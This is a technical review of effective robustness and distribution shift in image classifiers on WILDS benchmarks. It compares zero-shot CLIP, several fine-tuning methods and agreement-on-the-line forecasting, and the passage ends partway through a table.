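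More pretraining data did not reliably help either. The ImageNet-21k network was less accurate than the ImageNet one on new cameras and at the new hospital. On iWildCam, it had the lowest accuracy of the five networks on new cameras but the most effective robustness, about 3 points by the published line, because its ID accuracy was so low.

These comparisons use CLIP models from 2021 and classifiers on frozen features, so they don't show how newer image-text models, or networks pretrained on tissue slides, would perform on the same data.

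### What is in-distribution for a zero-shot model?

On FMoW, an ordinary model is trained on images from the same earlier period as the ID test set, and part of its accuracy drop on later images comes from losing that advantage. A zero-shot model doesn't have this advantage because it isn't trained on FMoW.

Suppose a zero-shot model has 30% accuracy on both the older and the later FMoW images. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted predicts 25.4% on the later images, so the model would have 4.6 points of effective robustness just because both sets are equally unfamiliar to it. An ordinary network on the line would have none, even with 53% accuracy on the later images.

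Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 without further training, which helps separate this effect from the difficulty of a test set. These networks were closer to the diagonal than models trained on CIFAR-10, but they still lost some accuracy on a replica of the CIFAR-10 test set, which suggests that the replica is also harder for current methods.

The remedy of Shi and colleagues, a plane fitted to two ID test sets, takes four steps:

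1. Make an ID test set for each training dataset. For captioned images, they match the captions to ImageNet class names automatically and hold out a balanced set of images.
2. Train many models on each dataset, on random subsets of it, and on mixtures of the two datasets in different proportions.
3. Measure each model's accuracy on both ID test sets, $x$ and $y$, and on the OOD test set.
4. Fit a plane that predicts OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies:

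$$\text{logit(predicted OOD accuracy)} = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b.$$

The plane then takes the place of the baseline line in the calculation of effective robustness.

For models trained on LAION, an open collection of captioned web images, adding the second test set raised the $R^2$ on ImageNet-Sketch from 0.281 with a line to 0.937 with a plane. Across four shifted test sets, the average effective robustness of the LAION models fell from 5.96 points to 0.00, and that of the YFCC models from 2.59 to 0.77.

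A good fit alone does not prove that the two groups are equally robust, because two parallel lines always lie in a common plane. If the ImageNet models and the LAION models formed parallel lines with different ID accuracies, one plane would fit both groups even if their OOD accuracies were far apart. The models trained on mixtures are a better test because they need not lie on that plane. In the LAION comparison, the average effective robustness of these 56 models fell from 3.32 points to 0.16.

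The best evidence comes from models that were not used in the fit. Shi and colleagues downloaded CLIP models that others had trained on LAION and compared the two measures. The table gives effective robustness in points.

| OOD test set | With ImageNet as the only ID test set | With ImageNet and LAION |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 39.8 | 7.5 |
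| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 38.9 | −1.3 |
| ObjectNet (objects with unusual backgrounds and angles) | 6.9 | −1.4 |
| Average | 22.6 | 1.3 |

Most of the apparent advantage disappears, though a 7.5-point gain remains on ImageNet-R. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers once the comparison takes both kinds of training data into account. This fits Fang and colleagues' finding that the training method contributes little to robustness. CLIP is still a better choice for classifying drawings than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy.

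Shi and colleagues used only variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and their method would be hard to apply to WILDS. It requires knowing what the model trained on, and OpenAI has not released CLIP's training set. It also assumes that the two ID test sets are closer to each other than to the OOD test set. That is plausible for ImageNet photos, web photos and sketches, but implausible for FMoW, where the older and later satellite images resemble each other much more than either resembles ordinary web photos. Fitting a good plane also requires about a hundred trained models, including many trained on captioned images.

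### Test data in the pretraining set

A large pretrained model may also have seen the test images, because the WILDS datasets are public and its training data may cover a large part of the web. Shi and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, although OpenAI considered direct overlap between CLIP's training data and such test sets unlikely.

In a milder form of the problem, the model has seen the new domain but none of the test images. For example, FMoW's OOD images are from 2016 to 2018, and a model trained on web images collected in 2020 may have seen other satellite photos from those years.

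The evidence that such exposure matters is limited. Miller and colleagues included a CIFAR-10 model trained on extra unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10 and two later replicas. The extra data may have included images from the replicas, yet the model was exactly on the line. Two models trained on the same collection with another method were above the line for one replica and below it for the other. Unlabelled copies of test images therefore don't seem to give a reliable advantage, though captioned copies could be more useful.

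CLIP's scores of 50.5% and 51.6% on Camelyon17 are too low for memorised test labels to be a concern. Memorisation is a greater concern for newer models with high scores. The cleanest check would be to test those models on photos taken after their training data was collected, such as a new season of camera-trap images.

Both problems affect how to read a check by Salaudeen and colleagues. Their OODSelect method finds subsets of OOD data on which models with better ID accuracy do worse. They tested whether the same reversal appears in zero-shot image-text models, and found that it generally does not. Even the weakest correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected subsets was strongly positive on most datasets:

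| Dataset | Weakest correlation among zero-shot models |
|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 1.00 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.94 |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 0.84 |
| PACS (drawings and photos of objects) | 0.78 |
| VLCS (everyday objects from four photo collections) | 0.62 |

They warn against taking this as evidence that image-text models are robust to spurious correlations. Both the ID data and the selected subsets may be unfamiliar to a zero-shot model, since it was fine-tuned on neither, or both may be familiar because its pretraining data included these public datasets. In either case, the comparison is not between familiar and unfamiliar data.

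OODSelect chose its subsets using models trained on the ID data, so the selected examples are ones where the features those models learned to rely on fail. A zero-shot model was not trained on data from the three Camelyon17 training hospitals, so there is no reason to expect its errors to follow the same pattern. A correlation of 1.00 is also compatible with very low accuracy. It means that models that do better on one set of patches also do better on the other. If most of the models are close to chance, a few better or worse ones can produce nearly all of the correlation.

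## What does fine-tuning do to a large model's effective robustness?

Fine-tuning a large pretrained model tends to raise its OOD accuracy but lower its effective robustness, because OOD accuracy rises by less than the line predicts from the gain in ID accuracy. Several methods preserve more of the effective robustness, and they work well on the ImageNet variants. There is less evidence from WILDS, because most papers report ID and OOD scores there but not effective robustness. On iWildCam, much of the reported OOD improvement is what the line predicts from better ID performance.

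### Effective robustness over the course of training

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tested pretrained networks after every epoch of fine-tuning. Some of the networks had learned from ImageNet and others from JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. The researchers fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and compared them with a line fitted to standard models. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, that line is

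$$\text{logit(OOD accuracy)} \approx 0.9225\,\text{logit(ID accuracy)} - 0.4896.$$

Midway through fine-tuning, the pretrained networks were clearly above the line. On the CIFAR-10 replica and ImageNetV2, their effective robustness peaked, then shrank and disappeared by the end, although accuracy kept rising on both the original and shifted test sets. Networks that started from random weights never rose far above the line. The pattern held for different architectures, learning rates and loss functions, and also when the researchers trained only the last layer. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, however, the same network that returned to the ImageNetV2 line kept some effective robustness.

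Larger networks and larger, more varied pretraining datasets gave higher peak effective robustness. Training on ImageNet between pretraining on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about one point.

At their peak effective robustness, the networks also made unusual mistakes. Andreassen and colleagues tested them on the 4.8% of ImageNet test images that no standard model classified correctly. The best network at its peak got 10% of these images right, 237 images spread over 198 classes, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. This supports Mania and Sra's guess that CLIP lies off the line because it errs on different images. But a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet still made more unusual mistakes than standard models and had almost no effective robustness, so unusual mistakes are not enough to give a model effective robustness.

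The researchers tried several ways to prevent the loss of effective robustness during fine-tuning, but none worked. One hypothesis was that the network loses robustness because it forgets its pretraining. Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet photos into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but did not improve effective robustness on the CIFAR-10 replica. Reusing the ImageNet class labels during fine-tuning did not help either, nor did changing the order of easy and hard examples.

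### Does the same thing happen on WILDS?

Ramanujan and colleagues ran a similar check on iWildCam and found no such rise and fall. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks for 12 epochs and measured each network's distance from a line after every epoch. The distances fluctuated around zero with no trend.

The two studies measure distance from different lines. Andreassen and colleagues used a line based on models that had mostly seen only the ID training set. Ramanujan and colleagues used the line that Miller and colleagues had fitted to ImageNet-pretrained networks after fine-tuning on iWildCam, which is already above the line for networks trained from scratch. A distance of zero from this higher line therefore means that the network keeps the usual advantage of pretraining, not that it has lost its effective robustness.

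The choice of line does not fully explain the difference in results. If iWildCam networks had a temporary peak in effective robustness, they would be above the pretrained line midway through training and fall back to it later. The difference seems to come from the datasets, much as one network had different results on ObjectNet and ImageNetV2. A small peak could still have been missed, because macro F1 is noisy and the first measurement came after a full pass through about 130,000 photos.

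In preliminary experiments, Ramanujan and colleagues also fine-tuned several CLIP models on iWildCam, including OpenAI's models and two trained on only about 15 million captioned images. All of them were on the same line as the ImageNet-pretrained networks. CLIP's larger pretraining sets moved the models along this line without increasing their effective robustness.

FMoW looks more like ImageNetV2. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports average accuracy for CLIP models before and after fine-tuning. It does not report the models' effective robustness, but that can be calculated from these accuracies and the FMoW line published by Baek and colleagues.

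| CLIP model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy the line predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 20.4 | 23.5 | 17.1 | +6.5 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 69.4 | 61.2 | 62.5 | −1.3 |
| ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 27.1 | 28.1 | 22.9 | +5.2 |
| ViT-L/14, fine-tuned | 73.3 | 66.3 | 66.6 | −0.3 |

Fine-tuning more than doubled OOD accuracy and left the models on the line or slightly below it. The zero-shot models' advantage arises mostly because, as described earlier, old and new satellite images are about equally unfamiliar to a model trained on neither. The calculation is approximate because Yuan and colleagues list two ID scores per model, and their description of the dataset does not match the published sizes of the WILDS splits. The table uses the second score. Using the first would shift the results by up to about two points but leave the pattern unchanged.

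### Training the last layer first

One possible reason fine-tuning reduces effective robustness is that it changes a network's features unevenly. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) analyses this in a two-layer linear network, where the first layer turns the input into features and the second, the head, turns the features into a prediction.

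Suppose the input has two coordinates and the correct answer is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. Pretraining has produced the perfect feature $x_1 + x_2$, so the head only has to multiply it by 2. In the ID data, $x_2$ is always 0.

- A linear probe freezes the feature and learns the multiplier 2 from $x_1$ alone. Its prediction is also right when $x_2$ varies.
- Fine-tuning from a head of 0 changes the head and the feature's weight on $x_1$ together. Training stops when their product is 2, with a head of about 1.25 and a weight of about 1.60. The weight on $x_2$ never changes, because the training data contain no information about it. The network therefore multiplies $x_2$ by 1.25 instead of 2.
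- Fine-tuning from the linear probe's head starts with no training error, so nothing moves and the prediction stays right everywhere.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with good pretrained features and a large enough shift, fine-tuning from a random head does worse OOD than a linear probe at every point in training, so stopping early does not fix the problem. They suggest the third option, often called LP-FT, which trains a linear probe and then fine-tunes all the weights from there. Their guarantee covers only perfect features, for which the linear probe alone would be enough.

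Across ten shifts, average OOD accuracy was 59.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 66.2% with a linear probe and 68.9% with LP-FT, which also had the best average ID accuracy, at 85.7%. Roughly as the theory predicts, fine-tuning on a dataset of animal photos changed the features of ID images more than those of OOD images (average distances of 0.0188 and 0.0167), and LP-FT changed both far less.

Kumar and colleagues did not test iWildCam. For FMoW, they used their own split, with training images from North America and OOD images from Africa and Europe.

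| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 56.5 | 32.0 |
| Linear probe | 49.1 | 36.6 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 51.8 | 36.8 |

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* does not report effective robustness, and the published FMoW line does not apply to its data split. Its scores still show that linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) has at least 4.8 points more effective robustness than fine-tuning alone. LP-FT has lower ID accuracy, so any rising line predicts lower OOD accuracy for it, yet its OOD accuracy is 4.8 points higher. Compared with the linear probe alone, LP-FT gained 2.7 points of ID accuracy and almost no OOD accuracy, so fine-tuning after the probe added no effective robustness on this dataset.

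### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, leave fine-tuning as it is and change the network afterwards. Their method, WiSE-FT, has two steps:

1. Fine-tune the zero-shot model, starting from a classifier built from the class descriptions.
2. Average each weight of the zero-shot model, $\theta_0$, with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned model, $\theta_1$:

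$$\theta = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

The researchers recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when no better value is known. The average is a single network, so running it takes no more compute than running either original. Averaging two networks trained separately from random weights normally produces a useless network. Averaging probably works here because the fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot one and stayed close enough to it that the networks between them are accurate too.

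Their scores for CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 show that accuracy and effective robustness need not rise together. The last two columns are calculated from these scores using the line of Andreassen and colleagues.

| Share of fine-tuned weights, $\alpha$ | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNetV2 accuracy | ImageNetV2 accuracy the line predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 70.5 | 64.7 | +5.8 |
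| 0.25 | 84.2 | 77.5 | 74.2 | +3.3 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 77.7 | +1.8 |
| 0.75 | 87.0 | 78.8 | 78.0 | +0.8 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 76.8 | 76.9 | −0.1 |

The zero-shot model has the most effective robustness but the lowest accuracy on ImageNetV2. The equal mixture of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models has the highest accuracy, but less than a third of the zero-shot model's effective robustness. Its ImageNetV2 accuracy is 2.7 points higher than the fine-tuned model's. Greater effective robustness accounts for 1.9 of those points, and the other 0.8 is the gain the line predicts from higher in-distribution accuracy.

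It also reduces the risk from choosing the wrong settings. Two fine-tuning runs with learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003 differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the shifted test sets, so ID accuracy alone does not reveal how much they differ under shift.

Wortsman and colleagues tested the same size of model on WILDS, with the following scores:

| Dataset and score | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Averaged, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
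|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, ID accuracy | 28.0 | 73.3 | 73.0 |
| FMoW, worst-region OOD accuracy | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| iWildCam, ID macro F1 | 15.1 | 52.1 | 55.8 |
| iWildCam, OOD macro F1 | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |

They show effective robustness in scatter plots but give no line for either dataset. Comparing the two trained models on FMoW doesn't require one, because ID accuracy fell slightly and so the whole 3.5-point gain in worst-region accuracy is a gain in effective robustness.

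On iWildCam, both the ID and OOD scores rose, the OOD score by 6.2 points. The best available guide to how much of this OOD gain to expect is the line that Singh and colleagues fitted to ImageNet-pretrained models, though their metric was not macro F1. By that line, the ID gain alone would raise the OOD score by about 3.1 points, so the remaining 3.1 or so are effective robustness relative to those models.

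Later results are less favourable. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) applied equal averaging to several fine-tuning methods. Averaging improved results on DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP is strong, but worsened them on iWildCam. Weak zero-shot performance cannot fully explain this, since Wortsman and colleagues' zero-shot model was also weak on iWildCam. Differences in model size or fine-tuning settings may also matter.

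### Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss

Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, keep training CLIP the way OpenAI pretrained it. Their method, FLYP, works as follows:

1. Replace each photo's label with a short description, such as "a photo of a zebra".
2. Compute features for every photo and every description in a batch of $B$ pairs.
3. Train the model to match each photo to its own description among the $B$ descriptions, and each description to its own photo.
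4. Update the image and text networks together, then classify new photos as zero-shot CLIP does.

With $f_i$ for the features of photo $i$ and $g_i$ for those of its description, both scaled to length 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log\frac{e^{f_i\cdot g_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_i\cdot g_j}} - \sum_i \log\frac{e^{f_i\cdot g_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j\cdot g_i}}.$$

If a batch contains two zebra photos, this loss treats the second photo's description as wrong for the first, although the two descriptions may be identical. This happens very often on iWildCam, where about a third of the photos contain no animal. Goyal and colleagues got worse results when they corrected this apparent flaw, and also when they kept the same descriptions but updated both networks with an ordinary classification loss. They have no full explanation for why the original loss works so well.

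A fine-tuned large CLIP model beat the best earlier iWildCam result, an average of more than 70 fine-tuned models, by 2.3 points ID and 2.7 OOD, but its effective robustness was not reported. Based on Singh and colleagues' line, the ID gain accounts for roughly 1.9 points of the 2.7-point OOD gain, so most of the OOD improvement is movement along the line.

For a smaller model, Goyal and colleagues report average gains over ordinary fine-tuning of 1.8 points ID across ImageNet, iWildCam and FMoW, and 4.2 points OOD across their seven shifted test sets. Some of the OOD gain is probably effective robustness, but five of the seven test sets are ImageNet variants.

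### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Yuan and colleagues add two penalties to ordinary fine-tuning. They randomly distort the training images to imitate new domains. One penalty then keeps the model's outputs on the distorted images close to those of the pretrained model, and the other keeps its outputs on each distorted image close to its outputs on the original. Writing $\tilde{x}$ for the distorted image, $f_\theta$ for the model and $f_0$ for the pretrained one, the loss is

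$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1\,\big|f_\theta(\tilde{x}) - f_0(\tilde{x})\big|^2 + \lambda_2\,\text{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\tilde{x})\big),$$

averaged over the images, where KL measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ.

On FMoW, the method raised the OOD accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 61.2% to 62.2% and that of ViT-L/14 from 66.3% to 67.3%, with almost no change in ID accuracy. Nearly all of the gain is effective robustness, which, measured against Baek and colleagues' line, rose from −1.3 to −0.4 points for ViT-B/16 and from −0.3 to +0.9 points for ViT-L/14.

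The iWildCam gains are much larger but are weaker evidence of effective robustness. For ViT-B/16, the OOD macro F1 rose from 22.3 to 39.3, while the ID score rose from 32.8 to 51.7. The line from Singh and colleagues predicts about 14 of those 17 OOD points from the ID gain alone. The baseline is also unusually weak, since other researchers report 35.6 for ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. With ViT-L/14, whose baseline was strong, the new method lowered the OOD score from 45.4 to 43.4, even though the ID score rose. This contradicts the paper's claim of consistent improvement.

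*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAE-FT, a method that tries to control which concepts the model uses. It first trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the pretrained model's image features as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many entries correspond to something recognisable, such as a ladder. During fine-tuning, a penalty discourages activating entries that were inactive in the pretrained model and changing the features in ways the dictionary cannot express. The model can still strengthen or weaken existing entries. On ImageNet, ordinary fine-tuning kept 19% of the active entries, equal weight averaging kept 43% and SAE-FT kept 78%.

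The table compares several methods on WILDS with CLIP ViT-B/16. StarFT, a 2025 method, builds on FLYP and uses text descriptions of misleading features. The simple penalty only keeps the image features close to their pretrained values. The middle column is again a rough estimate from the line of Singh and colleagues.

| Method | iWildCam macro F1, ID / OOD | Distance from the iWildCam line | FMoW, ID accuracy / worst-region OOD accuracy |
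|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8.7 / 11.0 | +3.4 | 20.4 / 18.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.2 / 35.6 | 0.0 | 68.6 / 40.2 |
| FLYP | 48.5 / 36.6 | −0.1 | 68.6 / 40.1 |
| Weight averaging, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 38.6 / 30.8 | +1.7 | 61.5 / 40.3 |
| Weight averaging, best $\alpha$ | 44.8 / 33.1 | −0.7 | 69.2 / 42.1 |
| StarFT | 50.1 / 37.1 | −0.8 | 68.4 / 41.0 |
| Simple penalty | 48.1 / 34.7 | −1.6 | 69.2 / 42.8 |
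| SAE-FT | 49.6 / 38.1 | +0.6 | 69.2 / 42.8 |

On iWildCam, every trained model is within two points of the line. SAE-FT had the best OOD score, but its standard deviation over three runs was 1.6 points, so its lead over StarFT could be chance. The methods differ mainly in how far along the line they move the model. This agrees with Ramanujan and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned CLIP models fall on the same line as ImageNet-pretrained ones.

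The differences are larger on FMoW. SAE-FT and the simple penalty both raised worst-region accuracy by 2.6 points and ID accuracy by only 0.6, so most of that gain is probably effective robustness. Since the two did equally well, the dictionary itself added nothing there. Equal weight averaging had the same worst-region accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning, but its ID accuracy was 7.1 points lower. Its effective robustness is therefore clearly higher, although it is no better at classifying the later images.

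On iWildCam, weight averaging does worse than the ordinary fine-tuning in the table because Morelli and colleagues copied the fine-tuning row from the StarFT paper and probably averaged a weaker model of their own. The best mixture should not do noticeably worse than the fine-tuned model it came from, since an $\alpha$ of 1 is that model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that averaging harms a well-tuned model on iWildCam. Testing that would require saving the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights from a single run and evaluating every mixture of the two on both sets of cameras.

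## Can the line be used to choose models or forecast their accuracy?

On FMoW, the line can be used both to choose models and to forecast their accuracy. The model with the best ID accuracy is usually among the best on the later images, and a method that needs no OOD labels predicted OOD accuracy with an average error of 1.3 points. Both uses are less reliable on iWildCam, and on Camelyon17 either one could lead a team to deploy a poor model.

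### Choosing the model with the best ID accuracy

Suppose a team has trained many models and has no labels from the new domain. The simplest rule is to deploy the model with the best ID accuracy. How often this picks the better of two models depends on how closely the models follow the line. If the two accuracies have a joint normal distribution on the probit scale, with a rising trend, then in a random pair the model with the higher ID accuracy also has the higher OOD accuracy with probability

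$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{R^2}}{\pi}.$$

The table applies this formula to the fits of Miller and colleagues.

| Models | $R^2$ | Chance that the better ID model is also better OOD |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 0.984 | 96% |
| iWildCam, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 89% |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | 0.536 | 76% |
| Camelyon17, trained from scratch | 0.40 | 72% |
| Camelyon17, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | at most 57% |

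These figures are for random pairs, which include models too weak to deploy. The rule does worse among a few strong models with similar ID accuracy, which is the choice a team usually faces. On Camelyon17, strong models with equal ID accuracy can have very different OOD accuracy, and Teney and colleagues warn that choosing by ID accuracy there can favour the model with lower OOD accuracy.

The trends on RxRx1 and in average accuracy on CivilComments are strong enough to make it reasonable to choose a model by its in-distribution accuracy, but that model may still do worse than others on some subset of the new data.

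Choosing the model with the highest ID score also assumes that all the candidates lie on the same line. On iWildCam, a pretrained network should do better on new cameras than one trained from scratch with the same ID score. On FMoW, this rule would favor Wortsman and colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP model over its weight-averaged version, which had slightly lower ID accuracy but did better in the worst region.

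### Choosing with labels from other domains

A team with labels from another new domain can choose the model that does best there. WILDS supplies an OOD validation set for this purpose.

On FMoW, choosing among ordinary models with this set would give nearly the same result as using ID accuracy, because accuracy on both the validation years and the test years follows a tight line with ID accuracy. The extra labels are more useful for comparing models that differ in effective robustness, such as the two CLIP models above, because ID accuracy doesn't measure that difference.

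On Camelyon17, accuracy on the validation hospital poorly predicts accuracy on the test hospital. It is unclear whether choosing models by validation-hospital accuracy works better than choosing them by ID accuracy, because Miller and colleagues' early-stopping experiment measured the scatter between ID and OOD accuracy and did not compare the accuracy of the models each method would choose.

A few labels from the hospital or region where the model will be used are better still. Suppose exactly one of two models is right on 10% of images. With 1,000 independent labelled images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is about $\sqrt{0.1/1000}$, or one percentage point, so a difference of three points would usually be detectable. A thousand patches from one tissue slide would be much less informative because they are not independent.

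### Does a better ImageNet model do better on other tasks?

People often choose an architecture by its published ImageNet accuracy rather than by comparing models on the task's own ID test set. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested this practice in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, using six datasets that researchers had collected for a practical purpose, not from the web. They fine-tuned 19 ImageNet-pretrained architectures, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, with ImageNet accuracies from 56.5% to 83.4%. They tuned the settings separately for each architecture, then fitted a line to the models above 70% on ImageNet.

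| Task | Points gained per point of ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Find proteins in microscope images | 0.29 |
| Name the animal in a camera-trap photo | 0.11 |
| Detect melanoma in photos of skin | 0.05 |
| Diagnose disease in cassava leaves | 0.02 |
| Grade diabetic eye disease | 0.01 |
| Classify land use in satellite images | 0.00 |

Ten more points on ImageNet were associated with about one more point on the camera-trap photos and almost no gain on four of the six tasks. The satellite images left little room for improvement, since every model above 60% on ImageNet already had more than 98.5% accuracy. Limited room for improvement does not explain the eye disease result, because stronger colour and geometric distortions of the training images raised the score by about 0.03, while a ResNet-152 did no better than a ResNet-50. The best competition entry on that task scored 0.936.

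None of these datasets is in WILDS, and the camera-trap test photos came from the same locations as the training photos. The experiment therefore measures how well ImageNet progress carries over to a new task, not how well a model performs on new domains. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt point out that it doesn't contradict the line. A newer architecture can move a model along the FMoW or iWildCam line only if it raises ID accuracy on that task, and its ImageNet score is weak evidence that it will. For four of the six tasks, average accuracy on the other five predicted the ranking of models better than ImageNet accuracy did.

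### Agreement on the line

The line could also forecast OOD accuracy, but fitting it takes OOD labels. Baek and colleagues avoid this by measuring how often two models give the same answer for an image, right or wrong, which needs no labels. They found a pattern called agreement on the line: the agreement rates of pairs of neural networks follow a tight line when the networks' accuracies do, with almost the same slope and intercept, and scatter when the accuracies scatter.

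Accuracy on the line does not imply that agreement rates follow a line with the same slope. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers can lie on the same accuracy line as neural networks, but their agreement rates have a different slope.

As an invented example, suppose that models A, B and C have ID accuracies of 60%, 65% and 72%. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Count how often each pair agrees on ID images and on unlabelled OOD images.

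| Pair | ID agreement | OOD agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55% | 46.5% |
| A and C | 60% | 51.1% |
| B and C | 70% | 60.7% |

2. Convert these rates to the probit scale and fit a line. Here the slope is 0.90 and the intercept is −0.20.
3. Check that the line fits tightly. If it doesn't, the forecast is unreliable, and so is choosing by ID accuracy.
4. Put each model's ID accuracy into the fitted line. For C, the probit value of 72% is 0.583, and $0.90 \times 0.583 - 0.20 = 0.325$, which is an OOD accuracy of 62.7%. The forecasts for A and B are 51.1% and 55.8%.

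Baek and colleagues call this version ALine-S. A second version, ALine-D, also uses how far each pair falls from the agreement line. For every pair of models $h$ and $h'$, it writes

$$\frac{z_h + z_{h'}}{2} = \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{OOD}}) + a\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(h)) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(h'))}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{ID}})\right),$$

where $z_h$ is the unknown OOD accuracy of $h$ on the probit scale, $a$ is the fitted slope, and the two agreement rates are those of the pair. Solving these equations together gives a lower forecast to a model that agrees unusually rarely with the others on the new data. Three models are enough for a solution. In the example every pair lies on the line, so both versions give the same forecasts.

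A team with only one model can save copies of it during training and compare those. On a replica of the CIFAR-10 test set, this gave an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 1.1 for a large collection of separately trained models.

### Errors on the WILDS datasets

The usual alternatives use a model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Average confidence forecasts accuracy as the mean of these probabilities on the new images. ATC (average thresholded confidence) sets a confidence threshold so that the share of ID images below it equals the model's ID error rate, then forecasts accuracy as the share of new images above it. The table gives each method's average error, in percentage points, from the experiments of Baek and colleagues.

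| Dataset | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| RxRx1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 13.3 |
| iWildCam | 5.0 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 |

On FMoW, the agreement line is slightly too high, so its forecasts of OOD accuracy tend to be a little optimistic. Its slope of 0.954 almost equals the accuracy line's 0.952, but its intercept is −0.121 instead of −0.163. For a model with 60% ID accuracy, the agreement line gives 54.8%, while the accuracy line gives 53.1%.

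On iWildCam, the slope is 0.411 for agreement but 0.700 for accuracy. For a model with 75% ID accuracy, the agreement line predicts 57.3% OOD accuracy and the accuracy line predicts 66.8%. Step 3 would catch this difference because the agreement line's $R^2$ is only 0.42 on iWildCam. On Camelyon17, its $R^2$ is 0.23. ALine-D still had the smallest error of these methods on Camelyon17, but its average error of 5.5 points is too large to tell most good models apart.

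### Forecasts for fine-tuned large models

The method needs models that make different mistakes, and models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network may be too alike. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena et al., 2024) compared three ways of making them differ: starting the final layer from different random weights, shuffling the training data differently, and training on different random subsets.

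Of the three ways of making the models differ, only random starting weights reliably gave an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. With shuffled data or random subsets, the agreement rates of linear probes on CLIP features still followed a strong linear trend, but it lay too close to the diagonal, so the forecasts were too optimistic. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photos, the average error was 15% of the true accuracy with random starting weights, 37% with shuffled data and 36% with random subsets. A tight agreement line is therefore not enough to trust a forecast without also knowing how the models were made to differ.

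The WILDS results below are for randomly initialized linear probes on CLIP features. Errors are again percentages of the true accuracy, so a 25% error on a model with 40% accuracy is 10 percentage points.

| Dataset | $R^2$ of the agreement line | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | above 0.95 | 14.3 | 7.3 | 12.2 |
| iWildCam | 0.85 | 22.1 | 25.3 | 37.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.59 | 10.1 | 6.4 | 6.5 |

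The FMoW forecasts are much worse for CLIP probes than for ordinary networks, where an error of 1.3 points on a model with 50% accuracy would be a relative error of 2.6%. ALine-S also did better than ALine-D, the reverse of the earlier result, so there is no good reason to prefer the more complicated ALine-D for CLIP probes.

A single line also cannot forecast accuracy for image models that differ in effective robustness, because those models lie on different lines. So a team should compare agreement only among models with the same kind of pretraining. The problem may be smaller for text. When Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned language models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families on question answering and text classification, all the models fell on the same accuracy line.

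### Ranking models without labels

Forecasts only need to rank the candidates correctly to be useful for choosing a model. Yu and colleagues tested ten forecasting methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD test sets. The table gives the rank correlation between forecast and actual accuracy for three of the methods on WILDS. COT (confidence optimal transport) compares the labels a model predicts on the new data with the true labels in the validation data. Dispersion measures how well the model's features separate the classes it predicts. The last column gives the number of methods with a correlation above 0.7. One of the ten does not apply to text.

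| Dataset | ATC | COT | Dispersion | Methods above 0.7 |
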